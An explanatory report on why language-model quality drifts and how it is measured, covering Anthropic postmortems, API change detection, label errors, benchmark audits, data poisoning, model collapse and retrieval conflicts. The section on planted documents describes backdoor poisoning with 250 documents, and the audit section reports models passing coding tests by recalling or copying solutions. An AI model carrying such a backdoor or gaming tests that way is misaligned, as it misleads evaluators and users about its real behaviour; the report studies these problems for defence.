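The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which has twice explained in public why users were getting worse answers, though outsiders can't check most of what it reports. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and early September of that year, when three faults overlapped.

One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic balanced the load between servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got several poor answers in a row while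 others noticed nothing.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The problem lasted until 28 August for the Opus 4 and 4.1 models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

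The third fault was in the step that finds the most probable tokens before the random draw. The software used a fast approximate method that, for certain batch sizes, returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token. A workaround for an earlier rounding problem had hidden the fault until engineers removed the workaround in late August. Anthropic confirmed the fault for Haiku 3.5, a small model, and suspects that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

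Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed these faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a fault may hardly change the final score, and the benchmarks were too noisy to show small drops. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random variation.

Noise can easily hide such a fault. Suppose accuracy was 60% on misrouted requests instead of 80%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Even in the worst hour, accuracy would have fallen by only 3.2 points.

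### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic published the second account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in April 2026. This time the causes were in the products built around the models. The problems affected users of Claude Code and two related products, but not companies that used the models directly through the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, because long reasoning could make the program look frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, which Anthropic considered a good trade-off. It announced the change inside the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

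A change on 26 March was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour away. The software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, then go back to keeping the full record, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude could continue a task but increasingly had no record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used its tools oddly.

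The bug got past human and automated reviewers and several kinds of automated test. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. Idle sessions are normal for some users, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. In a blog post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 idle sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

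The last change was an instruction to be brief. Opus 4.7 was about to come out and tended to be wordy, so on 16 April Anthropic told the models in Claude Code to write at most 25 words between actions and, unless the task needed more, 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. When engineers investigated the complaints, they ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The earlier tests apparently included too few tasks on which brevity hurts performance.

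### Monitoring from outside

Users who suspect a change don't have to wait for the provider to admit it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, devised a test that sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These fluctuate a little between identical requests, so the researchers collect several replies from each of two periods and average them. If token $i$ has an average log probability of $\bar a_i$ in the first period and $\bar b_i$ in the second, the difference over $n$ tokens is

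$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|$$

They test whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the replies from both periods into two random groups, recalculating $S$, and repeating this many times. If the real $S$ exceeds nearly all the shuffled values, something has changed. In trials on small models, the test could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

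The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They used a stricter rule, reporting a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so they did not count smaller changes. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

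Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. That is partly because most of the endpoints served such models, but these endpoints also changed at a higher rate. xAI and Azure had three changes between them and OpenAI had none, in about 11 endpoint-years of tracking for the three providers combined. The other seven providers had 34 changes in about 31 endpoint-years. An open-weight model can therefore be less stable than a proprietary one if somebody else is running it. Nebius and Lambda declined to give details of the suspected changes, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

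The test can't show what changed or whether the answers got worse. A shift might come from new chips, a repaired fault or a better model. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, so the cause was probably a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. The test can also miss serious faults. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a day's 24 samples will usually contain none of them. Monitoring the API also wouldn't have revealed the three changes to Claude Code.

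Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. They therefore looked for prompts on which a model's two most likely tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, the model sometimes answers such a prompt with one token and sometimes with the other, but a tiny change in the model can make it produce the same one every time. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched an entry in the public change log of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

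### Drift compared with ordinary variation

Checking whether a language model's answers have changed requires asking the same questions again, but answers vary from run to run even when the model stays the same. Chen and colleagues measured this variation in one of their tests. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, but two runs of the March version differed on only 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the change.

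Many studies lack such a baseline. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its own tests of ChatGPT-5 through the API in October 2025 with results from mid-August. ChatGPT-5's balance between good and bad behaviour had reversed, while the balance for an older model, ChatGPT-4o, was about the same. The older model's stability makes a change in the testing method a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out, because the August results came from a different group's original benchmark.

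Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares each model with itself as a standard part of the method. He asks every question twice and treats the difference between the two sets of answers as noise. One set of questions tested whether a model would turn down money, access or influence that it didn't need for its task. On these questions, two samples from the same unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

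From this noise he calculates the smallest drift that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. (A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true drift has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for the result to be significant 80% of the time.) This limit was about 3 points for a model that reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points without reasoning. Halving the limit would take four times as many questions. A study that reports no drift without giving such a limit might have missed quite a large drift.

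Kaplan checked the method by fine-tuning two small open models on medical advice, some of it harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, one model still behaved almost normally as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, the same model chose the unselfish answer 30 points less often than a version trained only on good advice. He created this drift deliberately, so it doesn't show how often providers' updates cause anything similar. But it suggests that safety test results at one reasoning setting may not hold at another, and operators often change that setting to save time or money.

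### Version pinning and regression tests

A developer can guard against some changes by pinning a version, which means requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias. All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey offer dated or numbered names, but only five document a name that developers can pin, and two publish a full list of which snapshot each alias points to. None lets outsiders verify that the model answering their requests is the one in the provider's published safety evaluations.

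Pinning would have protected a developer from the switch between the March and June versions of GPT-4, but not from Anthropic's server faults, because a pinned model runs on the same servers as any other. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift in a Claude model whose name, according to Anthropic, always refers to the same weights and configuration. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs, and later in all of them. One component of the bias the study measured had halved while another hadn't changed, so a single overall score could have hidden the drift.

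A pinned version also disappears when the provider retires it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models whether to invest in startups whose pitches were identical but whose founders differed in name and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available in the same way a year later, and providers' notice periods ranged from zero to six months. The remaining model still favoured founders from elite universities, but by about a fifth less than before. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, so an audit can still be accepted after the model it describes has been retired.

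Regression tests are fixed sets of requests that a developer reruns after any change to check that what used to work still does. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends grouping them by risk and setting a separate minimum pass rate for each group. A programming assistant might have to pass 95% of its tests of database code and produce correctly formatted output every time. With only an overall pass rate, an improvement in one group can hide a failure in another. A formatting check would have caught the formatting marks that GPT-4 began adding to its code in 2023.

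Such tests can stop a developer from adopting a new version that fails. If the provider changes the model without changing its name, the tests can only detect the damage afterwards. They also cover only the situations that somebody thought to include, as Anthropic found with idle sessions. Rare failures take many runs to find. If a model breaks the required format in 1% of its answers, a test with 50 requests will miss the problem 61% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it takes about 300 requests.

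A failed test doesn't show what caused the failure. In a small trial, Chishti and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write a database function, and its code passed every check one day but failed one the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the servers. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and some answers varied between runs on the same version, so chance could also explain the failure.

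## Poor data: wrong labels, planted text and recycled output

A model can also fail a test because the answer key is wrong. If the training data contain the same mistake, the model may learn it and will then pass the test but give wrong answers in use. Training data can have other problems. Somebody may plant text to make a model misbehave, and a growing amount of the text online comes from other models.

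### Random mistakes in the labels

A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "fraud" or "honest" for a payment. Suppose that careless clerks flip a share $e$ of the labels at random. If a share $p$ of some kind of payment is really fraudulent, the share with a "fraud" label is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, this is above one half exactly when $p$ is, so the more common label is still the right one. A model that follows the majority of similar examples will then get the answer right if it has enough of them. For example, if a kind of payment is always fraudulent but 20% of its labels are flipped, a single example gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, the majority of five examples 5.8% of the time, and the majority of 25 only 0.04% of the time. With 40% flipped, the majority of 25 is still wrong 15% of the time, so the model needs far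 more data.

Wrong labels distort predicted probabilities more than yes-or-no answers. If 1% of payments are fraudulent and the clerks flip 5% of the labels, 5.9% of payments will be labeled "fraud". A model trained on them would still classify a typical payment as honest, but would overestimate the risk of fraud nearly sixfold. A bank that knew $e$ could correct this by solving the equation for $p$.

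A very flexible model may memorise the wrong labels instead of learning the general pattern. A neural network usually learns general patterns first, because a pattern that holds for thousands of examples lowers the average error quickly, while each wrong label needs its own adjustment. If training goes on long enough, the network memorises the wrong labels as well. In the extreme case, if 20% of labels were wrong, a model that copied the label of the most similar training example would be wrong 20% of the time, however much data it had.

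Stopping training early or using a smaller model limits memorisation of both wrong labels and rare correct ones. If the data contain just one patient with a rare disease, nothing in the data shows whether that label is a mistake or a real exception, so a model that ignores such examples will also miss rare diseases.

### Mistakes with a pattern

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked widely used datasets for *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* and found that most of the labelling mistakes had a pattern. For example, someone labelling photographs is more likely to call a tiger a cheetah than a CD player. The paper mentions earlier research that had concluded that wrong labels were no major concern, partly because deep neural networks seemed naturally robust to them. That conclusion is reasonable for random mistakes, but less so for mistakes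 with a pattern.

More data doesn't correct a mistake like this. The effect depends on the share of wrong labels within each group of cases that the model can recognise, so the overall share can be misleading. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 insurance claims have the wrong label. If the mistakes are spread evenly, correct labels outnumber them in every group. But if 45 of them are among the 60 claims about flooded basements, three quarters of the labels in that group are wrong, and the model will learn the wrong answer for it. Training on a million claims with the same proportions would reinforce the mistake.

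By the same reasoning, the labellers' occasion noise mostly averages out in training, like the judges' bad moods. Their level noise does too, if there are many labellers and each gets a random selection of records. But if one severe labeller handles every record from a particular hospital, the model can learn to associate the hospital's name with severe answers and so become biased against that hospital's patients. The model also learns any mistake that most labellers share, however the records are assigned.

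Many developers have several people label each record and take the majority answer. As with repeated answers from one model, voting doesn't remove a shared mistake. If a common misconception makes each of five labellers wrong 80% of the time, the majority is wrong 94% of the time. The majority answer also doesn't show how close the vote was. In an article that Discover republished, Kejriwal, who led the audit of common-sense tests, gives the example of judging whether "My dog plays volleyball" is plausible. If three people say no and two say yes, the dataset may record only "no", and a model that answers "yes" will be marked wrong.

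### A wrong answer key

If a model's true accuracy on yes-or-no questions is $a$, and a random share $e$ of the test's labels is wrong, its expected score is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

The second term counts wrong answers that match wrong labels, which are scored as correct. With 5% of the labels flipped, a perfect model scores 95%, a 99% accurate model scores 94.1%, and a 97% accurate model scores 92.3%. The better model still scores higher on average, by 1.8 points instead of 2. But the weaker model makes three times as many mistakes, while its measured error rate is only about 30% higher. On a large test, a score well above 95% is suspicious, because a model can get one only by reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

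Kejriwal warns that if one system scores 85% and another 91%, noise in the labels may mean that the improvement is not real. This is too pessimistic if the labels are flipped at random. With 5% flipped, a measured gap of 6 points corresponds on average to a true gap of 6.7. His concern is more justified for public leaderboards, where he notes that rival systems typically differ by less than 1%, because a few wrong labels can then decide which comes first.

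Labelling mistakes that follow a pattern can reverse the ranking of two models even when the gap in their accuracy is large. Suppose 50 labels in a test of 1,000 questions are wrong in a way that a model can learn. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Another model repeats all 50 mistakes and gets 20 other questions wrong, so it scores 98% although its true accuracy is 93%. A developer who went by the scores would pick the worse model, even on a longer test with the same kind of mistakes.

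### Audits of well-known tests

Northcutt and colleagues audited ten standard test sets of images, text and sound, and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The estimates ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings. Their software flagged examples where a trained model's prediction conflicted with the label. Five paid workers then judged each flagged example, except in the largest sets, where they judged only a sample.

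On ImageNet, the photograph collection that D'Amour and colleagues also used, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, or 5.8%. Experts later checked a sample of the photographs that the software hadn't flagged and rejected about 16% of those labels, which would put the total near 20%. These counts include more than clear mistakes. The workers agreed on a replacement for fewer than half of the 2,916, and most of the labels that the experts rejected in the unflagged sample were for photographs with two correct labels.

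Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. On the 1,428 photographs with an agreed replacement label, however, NASNet ranked first against the original labels but 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, rose from last to first. Larger models may have learned more of the mistakes in their training labels, or developers may have kept the designs that scored best on a faulty test. Northcutt and his co-authors couldn't tell these explanations apart. Their method may also have favoured ResNet-18, because the suggested replacements came from the predictions of a closely related model, ResNet-50. The researchers recommend spending money on correct test labels first, even if that leaves less for the training labels.

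Those tests belong to an earlier generation of models. Audits in 2026 found far higher rates of faults in tests for leading language models, but the percentages refer to different things:

| Test | What the reviewers examined | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, all of them ones that an OpenAI model often failed | 59.4% of the 138 |
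| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 problems, all flagged by an automatic filter | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731 |

FrontierMath is a test made up of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, reported on its web page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human checkers then found even more. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

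The answers in FrontierMath are often whole numbers or formulas, so a wrong answer will almost never match a wrong key by luck. The second term of the formula is therefore close to zero, and each wrong key lowers the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If every fault had been a wrong key, that limit would have been 58%. Some faults may have been in the wording of the problems, in which case the limit was higher.

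SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a bug in real software and uses hidden tests to check the model's repair. OpenAI built the set from an older one in 2024 and had three engineers check each problem to remove faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, of the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found 82 of them (59.4%) faulty. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, because models are especially likely to fail faulty problems. The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362.

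Most of the faulty problems had tests that rejected correct repairs. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. In another problem, the tests covered three faults, but the description covered only one. If no model could solve any of the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure real progress.

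But models solved some of these problems, apparently because they had seen the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for, but GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each reproduced details of some problems or their official solutions. On such problems, remembering the solution helps a model more than being able to repair software.

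OpenAI therefore recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice later in 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents examined the flagged problems, and a researcher who reviewed the agents' findings judged 200 problems broken. In a separate review, five engineers per problem counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole set is broken. Its own models are evaluated on the test, so it isn't a neutral auditor, but it did report the two counts separately.

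The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 problems, but even by the lower count of broken problems, only 531 were sound, so the model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some tests were too lax and accepted incomplete repairs, but by either count there were too few lax tests to explain all the extra passes. Models may have guessed what overly strict tests required, or found the answer elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* says that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

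### Planted documents

Anyone can publish text online that a developer may later collect as training data. Data poisoning means publishing such text to make a model misbehave. One possible result is a backdoor, a hidden phrase that sets off unwanted behaviour in a model that otherwise works normally.

In October 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and tried to create a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish. With 100 planted documents, the backdoor didn't work reliably at any size, but with 250 it worked at every size. These results are evidence against an assumption in earlier research, described in the AI Security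 Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data.

The larger models had also learned from much more ordinary text. The 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. Random wrong labels do little harm when correct labels for similar cases outnumber them. That protection is probably missing here, because ordinary text hardly ever contains the hidden phrase and so provides almost no examples of a normal response to it. Ordinary testing would miss the backdoor for the same reason, so a poisoned model could get an excellent score and also pass a noise audit.

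Anthropic says it is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to plant more complex behaviours, or to poison models with more than 13 billion weights. Producing gibberish is simple and does little harm, and earlier studies found it harder to plant behaviours such as ignoring safety training. Attackers also have to get their documents into the training data, and the backdoor has to survive later training and the developer's defences. However, Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, which compared 24 models of up to 72 billion weights, found that larger ones were more susceptible to harmful training data.

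### How rare cases disappear

Text can damage a model even if nobody means it to. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that information is lost when each model learns from the output of the one before. They call this loss "model collapse".

Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. The model then generates 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor never learns that the disease exists, and no later model can recover that knowledge without outside data. If some documents do mention the disease, there may be one or three of them, and the successor learns whichever frequency results.

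Shumailov and his co-authors show that, under these idealised conditions, all the documents eventually become the same. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so the rare disease has a one in 1,000 chance. They distinguish early collapse, when rare cases start to vanish, from late collapse, when the output has little variety left and hardly resembles the original. Real models add further errors because their capacity is limited and their training is imperfect.

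Common words can take a long time to disappear. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculates that the number of generations before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text, so a word that occurred 100 times would last about 100 times as long as one that occurred once.

To test this on a language model, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. This reduced its perplexity from 115 to 34 (lower is better). The fine-tuned model then generated a dataset of the same size to train the next model, and so on for several generations. For models trained on no original articles after the first round, perplexity rose by about 20 to 28 points. That is a large loss in performance, although they would still do better at the task than a model with no fine-tuning. Given a passage about medieval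 church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random. This probably made rare phrases disappear faster. When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, performance fell only slightly.

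A model in the later stages of collapse may look consistent because its answers vary less and less as they move away from the truth. In the error equation, the variance term shrinks while the bias term grows.

### Keeping the original data

Developers can keep the old data when new data arrive. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. In one series, each model learned only from stories written by the previous model, and the error rose from round to round. In the other, the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, and the error stayed level or fell. The first series also had less data per model, so the researchers gave its models more machine-written stories in each round. They still got worse, but more slowly.

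They also explain the difference mathematically, using a series of simple linear models. Suppose that every model learns from all the data so far, in batches of equal size. By round $i$ there are $i$ batches. The first $i-1$ batches together point to the previous model, and the newest one points there too, apart from some fresh random error. Since the newest batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data, only $1/i$ of its error gets into the new model. The squared error therefore grows by $1/i^2$ in each round, and the sum

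$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots$$

never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. If each model learns only from the latest batch, all of the fresh error gets in every time. With the first model's squared error as 1, the results are:

| What each model learns from | 10th model | 100th model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest output only | 10 | 100 | None |
| The latest output only, but more of it each round | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
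| All the data so far | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The error has a limit of 1.64, but that limit is still 64% above the first model's error. The experimental results were also less uniform than the theory. When image models kept all the data, their error kept rising slowly. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they seemed to lose details such as glasses. The language models had at most 125 million weights, and their "original" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Machine-written text is therefore not harmful in itself, at least when a more capable model writes it for a smaller one.

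### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Much of the disagreement since then has been about what counts as collapse. *Position* (2025) argues that most people misunderstand the term, and found eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several, including one that requires the error to grow without limit, one that requires the variety of the output to shrink towards zero, and one that requires only that particular kinds of real data disappear. A series of face generators that stops drawing glasses might meet the third definition without meeting the first. Shumailov and Gerstgrasser can therefore both be right about their own experiments.

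*Position* also argues that the popular fear of collapse rests on a misreading of the evidence, because many experiments used unrealistic conditions. The clearest example is discarding all human text after every round, which no sensible developer would do. Keeping the original data is one remedy. Another is adding some new real data in each round, which prevented collapse in work cited by *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025).

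Machine-written text is still not as good as human text for training. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on real data plus everything that earlier models wrote ended up worse than models trained on the real data alone. In some experiments, mixing in real data also failed to prevent collapse. According to *A Tale of Tails* (2024), the image generator Stable Diffusion collapsed after repeated retraining on its own pictures of faces, even when as little as 3% of the data was synthetic.

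It is unclear whether larger models and datasets protect against collapse. With more data, rare cases should take longer to vanish, but *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse. We can't tell from results on models with 125 million weights whether size helps in models thousands of times larger.

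Real models learn from one another's output as well as their own. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of such models. In its mathematical setting, a model can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if the model supplying the data has stable sources of its own. A model collapses if it receives data, even through intermediaries, from a model with no stable source. A developer who collects text from the open web usually can't tell which case applies.

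That makes Gerstgrasser's remedy easier to apply to old knowledge than to new. Developers can keep the text they collected before language models became common, but it contains nothing about a drug approved last year or a law passed last month. For those, they need recent text, which is more likely to have been written by a model. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies share information about where text comes from, because it is unclear how to track machine-written text on a large scale.

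## Conflicting information: documents against memory and against each other

A language model can't learn in training about a law that parliament passes the following year. Many companies therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the context. The model can then draw on both the documents and the knowledge stored in its weights, called its parametric knowledge or memory. A knowledge conflict arises when these two sources contradict each other, or when either contradicts itself.

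### Three kinds of conflict

*MillStone* (2025) lists three kinds, following a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues:

- Context against memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, give the example of a model that learned that Argentina were the men's football world champions. That stopped being true when Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a recent match report in the context will contradict the model's memory.
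- Context against context. One web page says that a museum closes at five, and another says six.
- Memory against itself. A model says that a company was founded in 1997, but gives 1999 when somebody rephrases the question. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes rephrasing as a way to find such conflicts, though a model that is merely sensitive to wording can fail the same test.

Conflicts between a document and a model's memory often arise because the training data are old. If a fact has a 20% chance of changing each year, a model that learned it correctly has a 64% chance of still being right after two years (0.8²). Even a model trained after the change may give the old answer, because the training data can contain years of text about the old fact and only weeks about the new one. Conflicts also arise when either the document or the training data contain a mistake, a deliberate lie or planted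 text. According to *ConflictBank* (2024), earlier research focused mainly on misinformation.

Two retrieved pages can also disagree without either being wrong. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disagreements between documents into six types. In three of them, there is one correct answer, and a document gets it wrong because of misinformation, faulty reasoning or outdated information. In the other three, both documents may be right because they are about different people with the same name, express different opinions, or describe one thing at different levels of detail, as when one diagnosis names a syndrome and another names the germ that causes it.

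### A standard for a good answer

Probability theory shows how much weight each source deserves. Suppose that the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no. Source A is right 90% of the time and says yes. Source B is right 60% of the time and says no. If the true answer is yes, A had a 0.9 chance of saying so, and if it is no, A had a 0.1 chance of saying yes, so A's statement multiplies the odds of yes by 9. B's statement multiplies them by 0.4/0.6:

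$$1 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 6$$

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of 86%, so yes is the better answer, but far from certain.

This calculation assumes the sources make their mistakes independently. If B's statement appears on six websites that copied it from one another, they still count as one source, and the probability of yes is still 86%. Someone who wrongly treated them as six independent sources would get odds of 9 × (2/3)⁶ = 0.79, a probability of 44%, and would answer no.

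When a question has many possible answers, two sources that disagree may both be wrong. If source A is right 90% of the time, source B is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, then only A is right with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, only B is right with probability 0.06, and both are wrong with probability 0.04. If two wrong sources almost never give the same wrong answer, A is right in 78% of their disagreements, B in 13% and neither in 9%.

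A model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the harm a wrong answer does divided by the good a right one does. If it is 86% likely to be right, it should answer when $c$ is below about 6. For a drug dose, where $c$ might be 100, it should instead tell the user that the sources disagree and advise them to check.

A model's memory is one more source in this calculation. Nobody knows exactly how reliable each source is, but the example shows that reliability matters, as do the source's age and whether it copied another source. The question matters too. If a user asks what a contract says, the model's memory of the law is irrelevant, even if the contract misstates the law.

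### Why the early studies seemed to disagree

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model could answer correctly from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

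The researchers measured this with the memorisation ratio, which is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and replacement answers. If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the replacement 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. For T5, an early language model that the researchers fine-tuned to answer questions from a passage, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its own training data. For the largest version of T5, it reached at least 50%.

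Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that replacing a name leaves too many clues that a passage is unreliable, as when it calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. They first recorded what eight models answered from memory, then had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting a different answer. When both passages in the context contradicted a model's earlier answer, the memorisation ratio was only 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA, a set of factual questions. It ranged from 2.6% to 44.9% on yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

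In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tries to reconcile these and other results by distinguishing three situations. If a model simply receives a document, its answer should depend mainly on how coherent the document is. If the model's own answer is also a candidate, the result should depend mainly on how well the model knows the fact. If the instructions name a source, the instructions should matter most. On this account, Longpre and Xie both studied the first situation but used documents of different quality.

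He tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, each with a one-sentence document that gave a different answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the document's answer. The last column covers 100 of the questions and excludes replies that gave neither answer.

| Model | Document alone | After the model had answered from memory | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
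| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When the instructions said to use only the document, every model did so practically 100% of the time. After answering from memory, most models also held on to well-known facts more than obscure ones. GPT-5.5 switched on 95% of the questions about obscure subjects and 71% of those about famous ones. (In its discussion of safety, the paper mistakenly gives the 95% figure for famous subjects.)

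These experiments support the second and third parts of the framework fairly well, although Gemini hardly fits the second. They don't test the first part, because all the documents were single sentences of the same kind. Xie's study tested it by giving the same models both altered and fluent passages, and the models resisted the altered ones much more. Fouilhé's team then compared a bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens in 31 models. The passage made every model more likely to give the document's answer, with a median increase of 19 percentage points.

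Coherence can't be the whole explanation, because with the same kind of altered passage, Longpre's ratio was 29.5% on questions that T5 had trained on but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers weren't in the training set. Much of T5's reliance on memory therefore came from training on the answers. Models that had trained with less relevant passages also relied more on memory, presumably because the passages had often been useless. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two sets of questions when a model had trained with many passages per question.

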